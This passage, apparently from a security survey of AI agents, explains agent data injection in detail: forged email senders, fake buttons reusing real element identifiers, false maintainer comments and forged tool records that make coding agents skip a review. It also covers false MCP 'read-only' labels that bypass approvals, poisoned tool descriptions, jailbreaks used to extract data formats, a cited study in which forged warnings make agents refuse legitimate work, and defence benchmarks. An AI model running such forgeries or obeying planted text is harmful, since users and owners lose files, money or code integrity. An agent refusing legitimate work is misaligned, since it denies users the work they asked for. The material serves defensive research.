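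OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a separate top ten for agents. The list (OWASP, 2025) includes "Identity & Privilege Abuse", "Memory & Context Poisoning" and "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", which covers spoofed messages between agents. A forged approval would probably fall under the first of these three, although the example given there is an agent with leaked credentials. A team could test for leaked credentials, consider that category covered and never check whether the harness accepts an `approved` field from an untrusted source.

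## Attack experiments: forged senders, identifiers and tool records

Code audits can't find attacks in which the model misreads correctly stored data, so evidence about them has to come from experiments. The fullest set of experiments comes from Choi and colleagues, who introduced agent data injection (ADI) in July 2026. They tested their attacks on released web agents, coding agents and email assistants, then measured how often six models misread forged data under controlled conditions.

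### What the attacker controls and has to know

Choi and colleagues assume that the agent, its tools and the services it reads from all work as intended. The attacker can only submit content that outsiders are allowed to submit, such as a product review, a comment on a software issue or an email, and wait for an agent to read it. They can't change the system prompt or the user's request.

The attacker must also know how the harness lays out data for the model, because the forgery has to resemble that layout. Choi and colleagues recovered 13 layouts. They read one in published source code, saw four in tool output that the agents show their users, and found three by reverse-engineering software that ran on their own machines. The other five are produced on the vendors' servers, where outsiders can't observe them, so the researchers used jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to ignore its restrictions)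 to make the models reveal them.

These five would be the hardest for an attacker to obtain, because a jailbreak may fail. But according to The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026), the method worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini models, with varying effort. A company's larger and smaller models also tend to share a layout, so an attacker can question the smaller one, which is easier to jailbreak. A vendor that relies on keeping its layout secret therefore has much the same problem AT&T had when it relied on keeping its tones secret.

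### The two formulas on an email

Suppose the owner tells the email assistant: "If a colleague has asked for the supplier contract, send it to them." The inbox contains a stranger's email. In the notation introduced earlier, the parts of the model's input are:

- I: the system prompt and the owner's request
- T: the name of the mail tool, the field names, the message ID and the stranger's real address
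- U: the email's subject and body
- A: the text that the stranger added to the body to mislead the model

If A is an order to forward the whole inbox, the attack succeeds when the output roughly matches that of LLM(I + A, (T, U)), as though the owner had typed the order. For ADI, A is a forged email record in which Alice, a colleague, asks for the contract to be sent to a private address. That attack succeeds when the output roughly matches that of LLM(I, (T + A, U)), as though the mail service had delivered a message from Alice.

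The forged message from Alice contains a request, but the attack is still ADI. The owner has already told the assistant to act on colleagues' requests, so the attacker only has to give it false information about who is asking, not a new instruction. A filter strict enough to remove the forged request would also remove every genuine request from a colleague.

Because the formulas define success by the model's output, researchers can test for it without knowing how the model works internally. Choi and colleagues did this with ChatGPT and Claude, each connected to an email tool. When asked who had sent an email, the assistants named the person the attacker had written into its body. The researchers also connected Claude Code to the chat service Slack, where an ordinary workspace member posted a message whose text imitated a separate message from the channel's administrator. When the user asked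 for a summary, Claude Code attributed the false message to the administrator. These tests showed only wrong attributions, and no assistant sent a file because of them.

### Why models accept inexact punctuation

Many of the tools in these tests return JSON, a text format that puts field names and text values in quotation marks and encloses each record in braces. A parser always ends a text value at the next quotation mark, unless a backslash comes before it, so a mail tool can escape an email's body by adding a backslash before every quotation mark in it.

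A language model has no such rule built in. It receives the backslash and the quotation mark as part of a long text and predicts a continuation from all of it. An escaped quotation mark still looks a lot like an ordinary one, and the text after it still looks like a sender's name.

Choi and colleagues tested how close the imitation had to be by changing the characters in their forged records. These are the results for GPT-5.2 on JSON data:

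| Characters in the forged record | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Escaped quotation marks | 41.8% |
| Single quotation marks | 42.6% |
| Curly quotation marks | 43.3% |
| Dollar signs in place of quotation marks | 38.8% |
| Escaped quotation marks, with parentheses in place of braces | 35.8% |

A dollar sign never separates fields in JSON, but it worked almost as well as the escaped quotation mark. A tool that removed only quotation marks from an email's body would therefore give little protection. It would also have to remove many other characters, including some required in web addresses and file paths.

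The forgery's overall structure mattered more than its punctuation. Between 31.3% and 43.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when the attacker's text formed a complete record with the fields a real one would have, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% when it contained fake fields that didn't form a valid record.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a likely explanation. To study how models tell apart message roles such as "user" and "tool", the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text inside different role tags. Since only the tags differed, the probes could learn only how the tags affected the model. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation in which some passages were the model's own reasoning. On average, the probes gave those passages an 85% probability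 of being reasoning when the tags were correct, 83% when there were no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's.

That conversation involved one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but Ye and colleagues found a matching effect in the behavior of several other models. When they planted forged reasoning that argued for a harmful request, 61% of attacks succeeded. Only 10% succeeded after they reworded the forgeries to remove the model's typical style while keeping the argument.

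Ye and colleagues studied roles, so their experiments don't directly explain why a model misreads a sender field. But the same mechanism would account for the JSON results. If a model judges where text came from mainly by what it resembles, a wrong character should reduce an attack's success only slightly, while a badly formed record should reduce it much more.

### A false button with a real identifier

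Web agents usually give the model a simplified version of a page. A page-reading tool removes the layout code and invisible text, then lists the remaining buttons, links and passages, each with a description and an identifier. The harness keeps a map from these identifiers to the real elements on the page. If the model calls for a click on element 7, the harness looks up 7 in the map and clicks whatever element is listed there.

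Choi and colleagues used this arrangement to make an agent buy something:

1. The attacker studies a shop's page. The tool numbers elements in order, so the attacker can work out that the "Buy Now" button will be element 3.
2. The attacker posts a product review. One line of it imitates an entry in the tool's list and describes a "Read More" button with the identifier 3.
3. A shopper asks the agent to summarize the reviews. The model takes the imitation for a real button and calls for a click on element 3 to see the rest of the text.
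4. The harness looks up 3 in its map and clicks "Buy Now".

The attacker paired a genuine identifier with a false description and did not change the map or the page's real buttons. The harness therefore had no invalid value to reject.

The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Antigravity also listed each element's screen position, and the researchers could forge those coordinates to choose where the agent clicked. Besides shops, the attack could target cloud storage services where a stranger can share a file with the victim. A forged file identifier there might lead the agent to act on one of the victim's private files.

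The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gave each page element a random identifier at runtime. The attacker had to write the review before the shopper's agent loaded the page, so they couldn't know which identifier "Buy Now" would have. The model might still mistake the review for a button, but a click on it wouldn't reach "Buy Now". This protection works only if the attacker doesn't know the identifier. In the benchmark, the web attack worked again whenever the attacker had the right one.

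### A comment from a false maintainer

The attack on coding agents forged a person's identity. Developers often find fixes for an error in the comments on a public GitHub issue, where anyone can post. A careful developer might therefore tell the agent to apply only the fix that a maintainer suggested. The agent fetches the comments with a tool that returns each one with its author's name and role, and the model uses those labels to choose a fix.

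The attacker posts an ordinary comment from their own account. Its text includes what looks like the start of a second comment, in which a maintainer recommends a command that seems to solve the problem. GitHub's data still contains only one comment, under the attacker's name, but the model reads it as two. It picks the one with the maintainer's label and proposes the command, which runs the attacker's code on the developer's computer.

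Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all accepted the forgery. They fetched the comments through either GitHub's command-line program or its MCP server, and both routes were vulnerable. The command-line program can return JSON or plain text. In plain text, the attacker had even less to imitate because only line breaks and bold type separated the comments.

The developer in this example had followed sensible advice by telling the agent whom to trust. GitHub had recorded the author correctly, and the tool had passed that record on. The error arose only when the model read the result, after ordinary code had stopped handling the author's name as a separate value.

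### A code review that never took place

In the third demonstration, the attacker forged a larger piece of the agent's input. A contributor proposes changes to a project's code by submitting a pull request, which contains a written description and the changes. A developer might ask an agent to review the request and merge it if it looks good. The agent normally reads the description with one tool call and the code with another.

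The attacker puts malicious code in the changes and forged text in the description. The forged text imitates the end of the tool result that contains the description, then a call to the tool that fetches the code, and then a result showing a harmless edit. The model's history now appears to include both steps of the review, so the model reviews the harmless edit and proposes the merge without fetching the real changes.

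In the researchers' test on Claude Code, the forged result showed a small improvement to a password box on a login page, while the real change inserted a script into the page. Claude Code described the improvement, concluded that the request looked good and moved to merge it. The attack also worked on Codex and Gemini CLI, although the three products separate tool calls differently.

A forged tool record is more powerful than a forged name because a tool result can contain any kind of trusted data. An attacker could invent a passed security test for a coding agent or a price comparison for a shopping agent. A forged record can also make the agent skip a step, as it did here, whereas a forged name only affects how the model judges a comment it has already read.

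Harness code can have a similar flaw. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes research by Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi on software that accepted any data shaped like a model's tool call. In an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, a logged-in user could put a forged tool call in the last message of a request, and the harness would run the tool without calling the model. AWS fixed this by rejecting tool calls that come from the sender of the request.

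That fix was possible because a tool call in a structured request has its own data type, which code can recognize. A pull request description is a single piece of text, so code that looks for forged calls inside it would have to predict which passages a model might misread. The results with dollar signs suggest that these predictions would often be wrong.

### Why confirmation dialogs did not help

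Claude in Chrome and the three coding agents all asked the user for approval before the harmful step. Claude in Chrome's dialog showed the name of the website but not the button it was about to click. A shopper who had asked for a summary of reviews would have no reason to refuse. The harness could have shown the button's label, "Buy Now", since its map led to the real button.

The coding agents' dialogs were more specific. For the false maintainer's fix, Claude Code displayed the exact command and described it as a maintainer's suggestion. The model had written that description after misreading the comment, so a developer could not use it to catch the mistake. For the pull request, the dialog gave the correct number of the request to merge but did not indicate that the agent had skipped reading the code.

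This differs from the GhostApproval attacks, in which the dialog named one file and the harness changed another. Here the coding agents did what the developer approved, so they met the condition that an approval must match the action (a′ = a). Binding an approval to an action protects the user from a substituted action, but not from approving an action for a false reason.

Choi and colleagues conclude that users would probably approve, but they did not test this with users. Some developers would look up an unfamiliar package before installing it, and anyone who checked the pull request on GitHub's site could discover the real changes. But the researchers point out that a developer who has to repeat the review by hand gains little from asking an agent to do it.

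### The benchmark

The demonstrations show that the attacks can work on real products, but not how often they work. To measure that, Choi and colleagues built a benchmark of 157 cases. Of these, 112 use JSON records, with 57 from GitHub issues and comments and the rest from emails, calendars, cloud drives and reviews of academic papers. Most of the records came from real services, with personal details removed. The other 45 cases use artificial web pages in Nanobrowser's format.

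In each case, the model answers a simple question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment, how many events a calendar contains or which identifier belongs to the "Submit" button. The attacker's text is in a field that outsiders can write to, such as a comment body or file name. An attack succeeds if the model returns the attacker's value instead of the real one. The models received the data directly, without a surrounding agent or any added defence.

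| Model | Version | Success on JSON | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | preview | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | preview | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON figures are too close to rank the models. All six correspond to whole numbers out of 67, which suggests that each model faced 67 attacks. If so, the best and worst results differ by only eight attacks. Even without an attack, the models answered 15% to 19% of the JSON questions wrongly, so these were not trivial reading tasks.

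The web results vary much more, and they measure something slightly different. Web agents do not escape the characters that separate elements in their page summaries, so the attacker could use the real ones. A 100% success rate is therefore little evidence that inexact punctuation works. When the researchers replaced some of those characters with wrong ones, the success rate against GPT-5.2 fell to between 20.0% and 53.3%. Escaping would probably help more on web pages than in JSON, but many attacks would still work.

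Choi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 as an agent on simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. With no defence beyond the model's own training, 49.1% of 108 ADI attacks succeeded, compared with 0.2% of 935 instruction injections. This is the clearest evidence that resistance to planted instructions doesn't carry over to planted data. With most of the defences the researchers added, more than a fifth of the ADI attacks still succeeded.

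None of these percentages estimates how often ADI would harm someone in practice. For an attack to do harm, four things have to happen:

- The agent reads the attacker's text during a task.
- The task depends on the field that the attacker forged.
- The model misreads the text.
- The resulting action gets past the permission check and any human approval.

The probability of harm is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps have happened. The 157-case benchmark measures only the third step, because its designers arranged the first two and the models took no actions. The AgentDojo test adds actions, but the researchers still chose the tasks and placed the forgeries where they would matter. Nobody has measured how often real users give agents tasks of this kind on pages that contain a forgery. When The Hacker News covered the research in July, there was no public report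 of a real attack.

The benchmark could also understate the danger from a determined attacker. Someone who can post on a popular page can try several forgeries, keep the one that works best and wait for many agents to read it. A 31% chance of misleading each agent would then be more than enough to mislead some of them.

### Newer models and products

All six models now have successors. Choi and colleagues posted their results on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 three days later, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). No other team appears to have repeated the benchmark on newer models, so the figures are best read as a record of late 2025.

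Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all confirmed the attack was valid, but that his team had not heard of any released or planned fix. Several of the products have changed or disappeared for other reasons. OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas, the only browser known to have resisted the button attack, would stop working on 9 August. Google has deprecated Gemini CLI, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), which covers an unrelated flaw.

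Claude in Chrome now approves many actions automatically. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that don't match. In Anthropic's tests with attacks from professional red-teamers, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Claude Opus 5. With the classifier and another layer that screens web content, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% did against Claude Fable 5.

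Anthropic describes those attacks as malicious instructions hidden in web content, so the results may not apply to forged data. In the shopping example, the model tries to click "Read More", which fits a request to summarize reviews. The classifier could prevent the purchase if its input shows that the click will land on "Buy Now", but probably not if its input shows only the intended click on "Read More". In Choi and colleagues' tests, an older check that compares an agent's actions with the user's request let through 94 of the 108 ADI attacks.

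Evidence from related attacks is mixed on whether better models will solve the problem. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports a test of 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, using prompts that falsely claimed the authority to override a restriction. The models made the forbidden tool call in only 1.9% of 7,000 valid responses. That is encouraging, but the prompts openly asked for a prohibited action, whereas an ADI attack leaves the user's task in place. The models also included some as old as GPT-4o, so the low rate can't be due only to recent progress.

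Forged records of earlier work had the opposite result in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026). The attacker planted entries in an agent's memory that implied, in everyday language, that a safety step had already taken place. The forgeries succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the stronger GPT models and 44% of the time on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment tested only three older models, too few to show that capable models are generally easier to mislead. The result suggests that an attacker may not need to imitate a tool record's punctuation if a plain sentence will persuade the agent to skip a check.

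Xiao (2026) ran the closest later test of forged labels in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, a study of false warnings that make agents refuse legitimate work. The agents received documents tagged with how far to trust each source, and were told to check any warning against official records before refusing. Xiao then falsified the tags. Across 15 tasks, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 20% of the time with forged tags and 27% with truthful ones, while Gemini 3 Flash refused 7% of the time with forged tags and never with truthful ones. Each difference amounts to a single task. DeepSeek V4 Pro never refused in either case. Across 16 publishing tasks, forged tags had a slightly larger effect on Gemini 3 Flash, raising its refusals from 25% to 38%.

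Xiao's experiment differed from the ADI experiments in that it altered the tags directly instead of imitating them inside other text. But Gemini 3 Flash was tested in both studies, and it accepted 43.3% of the forged JSON records in the ADI experiments, so its resistance in Xiao's is more likely due to the setup than to a better model. Xiao's agents could check an official record that the attacker could not change. When Xiao changed that record as well as the tags, all three models refused at least 93% of the time. In the email and GitHub attacks, the model's only evidence of who had written a message was in the same text as the forgery.

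## Studies of labels and descriptions supplied by tools and data sources

In the email and GitHub attacks, the service recorded the sender correctly, but the model misread the record. A label can also be false from the start if the party it describes writes it. This can happen whenever an agent uses an outside supplier's tool, because the supplier tells the harness what the tool does and how risky it is.

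### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. A supplier publishes or runs an MCP server, and the harness requests the server's list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and the arguments the tool accepts. The harness copies these into the model's input so the model can choose a tool.

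An entry may also include annotations, which are short statements about the tool's behavior that the harness can use in its own code. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a post on the MCP project's blog, explains the four that concern risk:

| Annotation | Meaning | Value if missing | Possible use by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
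| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true | Show a warning if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | false | Retry a failed call if true |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems | true | Check its output for untrusted content if true |

When one of these annotations is missing, its default value is the worst case. If a harness follows these defaults, a supplier can only use the annotations to make a tool look safer, since marking it "destructive" restates the default.

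The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), states that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." "Clients" are the software on the harness's side. Each harness decides which servers to trust, and according to the blog post, most harnesses trust a server because the user installed it.

### How "read-only" can switch off an approval

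Suppose the email assistant's owner installs an inbox-tidying tool that deletes old messages, but its supplier has marked it read-only. If the harness requires the owner's approval only for tools not marked read-only, the tool will delete the messages without a prompt. The supplier has decided whether the owner sees a prompt, even though the owner's settings are intact and the harness's code works as designed.

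An annotation from an unknown supplier is untrusted input, so letting it change "ask" to "allow" breaks the rule that untrusted input may only tighten restrictions.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced the default behavior of 41 open-source agent applications and development kits. VS Code skips its approval prompt for tools marked read-only. Codex CLI skips its prompt for tools marked as not destructive and as either read-only or not connected to outside systems. In 32 of the 41, there was no approval step by default, so a false annotation had nothing to bypass.

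Yao and colleagues also paired the 25 applications they studied with a sample of destructive tools. In 60.7% of the pairs, the tool could run without enforced approval. They calculated that the share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. Trusting annotations would be much safer than the current defaults, though users would see many more prompts for harmless tools.

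The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools that were labelled safe and had no confirmation step of their own. This is an underestimate because the automatic search missed many destructive tools. Including them raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 products. The researchers also assumed that suppliers were honest, so these figures mostly reflect mistakes. A dishonest supplier could put any tool in this group by changing one value.

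Some tool suppliers add their own approval flag, such as a `confirm` argument that must be true before the tool deletes anything. The model fills in the arguments, so it can set the flag without asking anyone. Yao and colleagues tested this on five inexpensive models, using a note-keeping tool whose output contained planted instructions to delete a second note. When the instructions didn't mention the flag, the models still set it and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts. One model never attempted the deletion.

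### How accurate suppliers' statements are

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) recorded the annotations of 98,291 tools in the official MCP registry in July 2026. At least 52.8% of the tools were labeled read-only, and only 3.1% were labeled destructive. One publisher supplied a large part of the total, and when its tools are excluded, the read-only share is at least 26.0%. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't determine how many of the labels were accurate.

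*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their source code. It found a mismatch in 1,907 of 17,030 tools (11.2%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates.

About a quarter of the mismatches were undeclared side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere. These matter most for approvals, because a user who approves a search hasn't agreed to let the tool upload data. The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was tools described as doing more than they could, which is less dangerous.

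Human reviewers checked 200 of the model's "inconsistent" verdicts and overturned 8. They also checked 200 "consistent" verdicts and overturned 5. Since the model had judged far more tools consistent than inconsistent, it missed more mismatches than it falsely reported, and the true share of mismatched tools is probably closer to 13%. Shi and colleagues did not try to separate deception from carelessness, and outdated documentation could explain many of the mismatches.

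### Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity

The existing annotations describe tools. In "Trust and Sensitivity Annotations" (SEP-1913), Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI propose also labeling the data that tools return. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed the proposal as a draft in April 2026. The July specification has labels for a result's audience, priority and modification time, but not for trust.

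Morrow summarized the proposal in the discussion of a related one, *SEP-1862* (2025). A server could mark a result as sensitive, private, from the open world or possibly malicious, and record its source. A search tool could label each result separately, and sensitivity marks would stay with the data as the agent used it.

*Where Does MCP Security End?* (Krakauer and Schaad, 2026) describes a team that built an MCP server for transferring files and wrapped its content in provenance markers. The attempt failed because nothing in the protocol carried or recognized the markers. This was a single project, which one of the researchers observed as a participant, but any server that invents its own labels would face the same problem, and a shared format would help.

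Under SEP-1913, the server would still write the labels. A harness can safely act on a warning that a result may be malicious, but it can't treat a missing warning as proof that the result is clean.

SEP-1862 would give suppliers finer control over approval prompts. A tool that can both read and delete files currently has to be labeled destructive, so a user may see a warning before a harmless read. Under the proposal, the harness would first send the intended arguments to the server, which would return annotations for that particular call. This could prevent many unnecessary prompts if the annotations are accurate, but a malicious server could label a chosen deletion as read-only.

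### Poisoned tool descriptions

A supplier can also use a tool's description to give the model orders. *MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who runs one of the MCP servers connected to a user's agent. The attacker writes the names and descriptions of that server's tools but can't change the model or any other server. The tool whose description contains the orders never has to run, because the model reads the description before choosing which tool to call.

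Wang and colleagues distinguish two patterns:

- **An unrelated call.** The user asks for a new folder. A poisoned description tells the model that it must read a private login key before creating one, so the model calls a legitimate file-reading tool.
- **Changed arguments.** The user asks the agent to send an email. The model picks the right tool, but the poisoned description makes it use the attacker's address.

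Both are instruction injections, but they arrive in a field that some defences, including FIDES, trust. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem in CaMeL, where a policy may require an email's recipient to come from the user. The planning model reads the poisoned description and writes the attacker's address into its plan. CaMeL labels whatever the planner writes as coming from the user, so the address gets a false provenance label and passes the check. The researchers inferred this from CaMeL's design and did not include CaMeL in their performance tests.

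Their own defence, MindGuard, examines the model's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier part of its input as it writes. In a normal call, the user's request and the description of the called tool receive most of the relevant attention. In a poisoned call, the description of some other tool also receives a lot. MindGuard looks for this pattern in four steps:

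1. It divides the input into the user's request, each tool's description and any earlier results. It treats the name and the arguments of the new call separately.
2. It removes tokens that attract attention whatever the task, since they would distort the result.
3. For each part of the input, it squares the remaining attention weights and adds them up to get an influence score, w. Squaring keeps thousands of tiny weights from adding up to a large score.
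4. For every tool that the model did not call, it computes α = w(that tool) / (w(user's request) + w(called tool)). If α exceeds a chosen threshold, MindGuard blocks the call and names that tool as the source.

The researchers tested MindGuard on five small open models, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They report average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless calls across all thresholds. It ranged from 94.4% to 99.4% when the harmless examples contained no poisoned descriptions, and from 81.6% to 98.1% when they contained one that the model had ignored. MindGuard identified the right tool in 95.5% to 100% of the attacks it caught.

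For Qwen3-8b without step-by-step reasoning, a threshold of 0.9 caught 91.2% of attacks and raised false alarms on 0.9% of harmless calls made with a poisoned description present. A threshold of 0.5 caught 97.1% of attacks but increased the false alarm rate to 13.1%. These detection rates are based on only 68 successful attacks.

MindGuard needs access to the model's internal attention, so only the model's vendor or someone running an open model can use it. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker would struggle to influence a call without attracting the model's attention, but they offer no proof and did not test attackers who adapted to the defence. MindGuard also can't detect a false "read-only" annotation that only the harness's code reads, because the model's attention plays no part in how the harness uses it.

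### A text field that named the data source

Data sources can have the same problem as tools. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. The agent uses active inference, meaning it keeps an explicit estimate of the world and updates it with each observation. A separate language model, the explainer, writes a sentence about each action for the human operator.

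Every demand reading came with a text field called `source`. The attacker could write anything there but could not change the readings, see the explainer's instructions or reach it in any other way. In a real system, someone might gain this position by registering as a data supplier. The researchers put five kinds of planted instruction in the field and tried them on three models:

| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini |
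|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal earlier parts of the prompt | succeeded | succeeded | succeeded |
| Adopt a different role | failed | failed | succeeded |
| Corrupt the structured data | failed | failed | failed |
| Override the instructions directly | failed | succeeded | succeeded |
| Ignore previous instructions | failed | failed | succeeded |

The attack that worked on all three models extracted details such as the assumed capacity of the grid. The attacks targeted only the explainer, so none of them changed how much electricity the agent generated, but an operator who relied on the explanations could still be misled.

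These results are weak evidence about the individual models. The paper reports a single trial for each combination in one part but refers to a majority of attempts in another, and one chart conflicts with some of the results above. The models are also old. The experiment does show that a field meant to hold a source's name can carry instructions if the harness pastes it into a prompt unchecked. It did not test whether the explainer would accept a false source name as true.

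Raval and colleagues suggest limiting the field's length and accepting only values from a fixed list, but they did not test this. These limits would keep most instructions out, but a supplier could still choose another source's name from the list. The harness should therefore fill in the field itself, based on the connection that delivered the reading.

### When a self-declared label is useful

Suppliers usually know their tools best, and an honest label takes little effort to provide. Labels can give a tool a readable title, help a user find the right one or explain why a prompt has appeared. A company that runs both the agent and its MCP servers can reasonably use annotations to decide which calls need approval. Without any labels, a harness has to ask the user about every call or assess each tool some other way.

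The objection dates from the original review of the annotations, when MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a harness could use a flag that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer argued in the same review that harnesses should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The blog post suggests that if a label is useful only when it is true, something other than the label should enforce what it claims. For example, a false "read-only" label can lead to the loss of a user's files, while a false title causes confusion.

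Even an accurate annotation describes only one tool. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone but much riskier when the agent can also use one that sends messages to strangers. The supplier of the search tool can't know what else the owner has installed, so the harness has to assess the risk of the combination.

### Signatures, registries and local labels

A supplier can sign a tool's description and annotations with a private cryptographic key. The harness can then check that someone holding that key signed them and that nobody has altered them since. The signature does not show that they are true, because a dishonest supplier can sign a false "read-only" label. A thief who steals the key can also sign as the supplier. Krakauer and Schaad similarly point out that a component an attacker compromised before publication will still pass a checksum, which is a check for changes to a file.

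Shi and colleagues recommend that registries compare each tool's description with its code before listing it. This independent check would catch many honest mistakes, but automated reviewers miss some cases, and a supplier that runs its own server can change the code after the review. Shi and colleagues found their mismatched tools in servers from public MCP marketplaces, so a listing alone is weak evidence that a tool's description matches its code.

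With local assignment, the owner or an administrator decides which tools count as read-only and stores the decision in the harness's own settings. The label then counts as trusted input, as long as neither the supplier nor the agent can edit it. The harness also has to attach the label to the right server. According to the MCP specification, two servers may use the same name, so a label attached only to a name could be applied to an impostor server.

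The owner can still be wrong about a tool, and the tool can change later. A wrapper from the security company Trail of Bits records a server's configuration when the user first connects and requires manual approval for any update. It doesn't protect against a server that was malicious from the start, or detect a change to a remote server's code that leaves the published configuration the same.

If a tool should only read, the owner can restrict what it can do instead of relying on its label. If the inbox tool logs in with an account that has no permission to delete, it can't delete messages, whatever its supplier declares. That restriction covers only the mail account. A tool that runs on the owner's computer also needs a sandbox, and a tool that reads private mail could still send that mail elsewhere unless the owner limits its network access.

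## Defence experiments: what stops forged metadata

Choi and colleagues also used AgentDojo to measure how well existing defences stop ADI. They ran GPT-5.2 on 96 user tasks with each defence in turn, using the same 108 forgeries and 935 instruction injections they had tried on the undefended agent. They checked the agent's tool calls, the state of the accounts and the final answer to decide whether an attack had succeeded.

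The defences changed the success rate of the forgeries as follows:

| Defence | What it does | Forgeries that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 53 of 108 (49.1%) |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans incoming text for typical attack phrases | 54 (50.0%) |
| AlignmentCheck | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 49 (45.4%) |
| IsolateGPT | Makes a plan, then runs each app separately | 44 (40.7%) |
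| Random field names | Makes the format of real records hard to predict | 31 (28.7%) |
| CaMeL, no policy | Gives untrusted text to a separate model without tools | 27 (25.0%) |
| CaMeL, normal tracking | Also labels each value with its origin | 25 (23.1%) |
| Progent | Limits which tools and arguments the agent may use | 24 (22.2%) |
| CaMeL, strict tracking | Also labels actions that depend on untrusted values | 0 (0%) |

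Progent and the two weaker versions of CaMeL differ by only three attacks, too few to rank them. Just over half of the forgeries were in office tasks and only nine were in banking, so the totals are a poor guide to how safe payments would be.

### Checks on incoming text and on the agent's behavior

Prompt Guard 2 is a small classifier from Meta that detects explicit jailbreak phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) explains that this narrow scope is deliberate. An earlier version was meant to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted.

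In Choi and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the forgeries. A forged email from Alice might contain only a name, an address and a polite request. Choi and colleagues suggest training classifiers to recognize forged records. False alarms would probably be a problem again, because ordinary emails often quote earlier emails with their sender lines, and developers often paste JSON into GitHub comments.

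AlignmentCheck, from the same toolkit, uses a larger model to look for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's request. When Chennabasappa and colleagues evaluated it, they gave it the agent's reasoning and tool calls but left out the tool results, where a forgery would be. A checker that does read the tool results may still misread them as the agent does, because it is also a language model.

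AlignmentCheck, the older check, let through 94 of the 108 forgeries, though many of those failed anyway because they didn't mislead GPT-5.2. It referred the other 14 to a human reviewer, but only one of its explanations identified the forged data. The other 13 gave unrelated reasons, and a reviewer who looked into one of those and found nothing wrong might well approve the action.

### Fixed plans and restricted tools

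*IsolateGPT* (2024) describes a design in which a central hub plans the task and starts a separate "spoke" for each app. Each spoke has its own model and memory, and ordinary code passes messages between the spokes and the hub. This keeps one app's text from interfering with another app.

A forgery can succeed without changing the plan. If the plan is to read the inbox, find a colleague's request and send the contract, a forged record only has to change the address used in the last step. Choi and colleagues suspect that IsolateGPT did slightly better than no defence because a model that only runs planned calls attends more closely to the expected format. They also considered fixing every argument in advance, but the agent could not then adapt to what it finds. In the inbox example, the owner would have to know the colleague's address before the agent opened the inbox.

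Progent restricts tool calls instead. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. A model reads the user's request and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.
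3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. This one would, so it needs approval.
4. Another tool returns the user's Slack name. The model proposes limiting Slack messages to that name, and Progent applies the change automatically because it only removes permissions.

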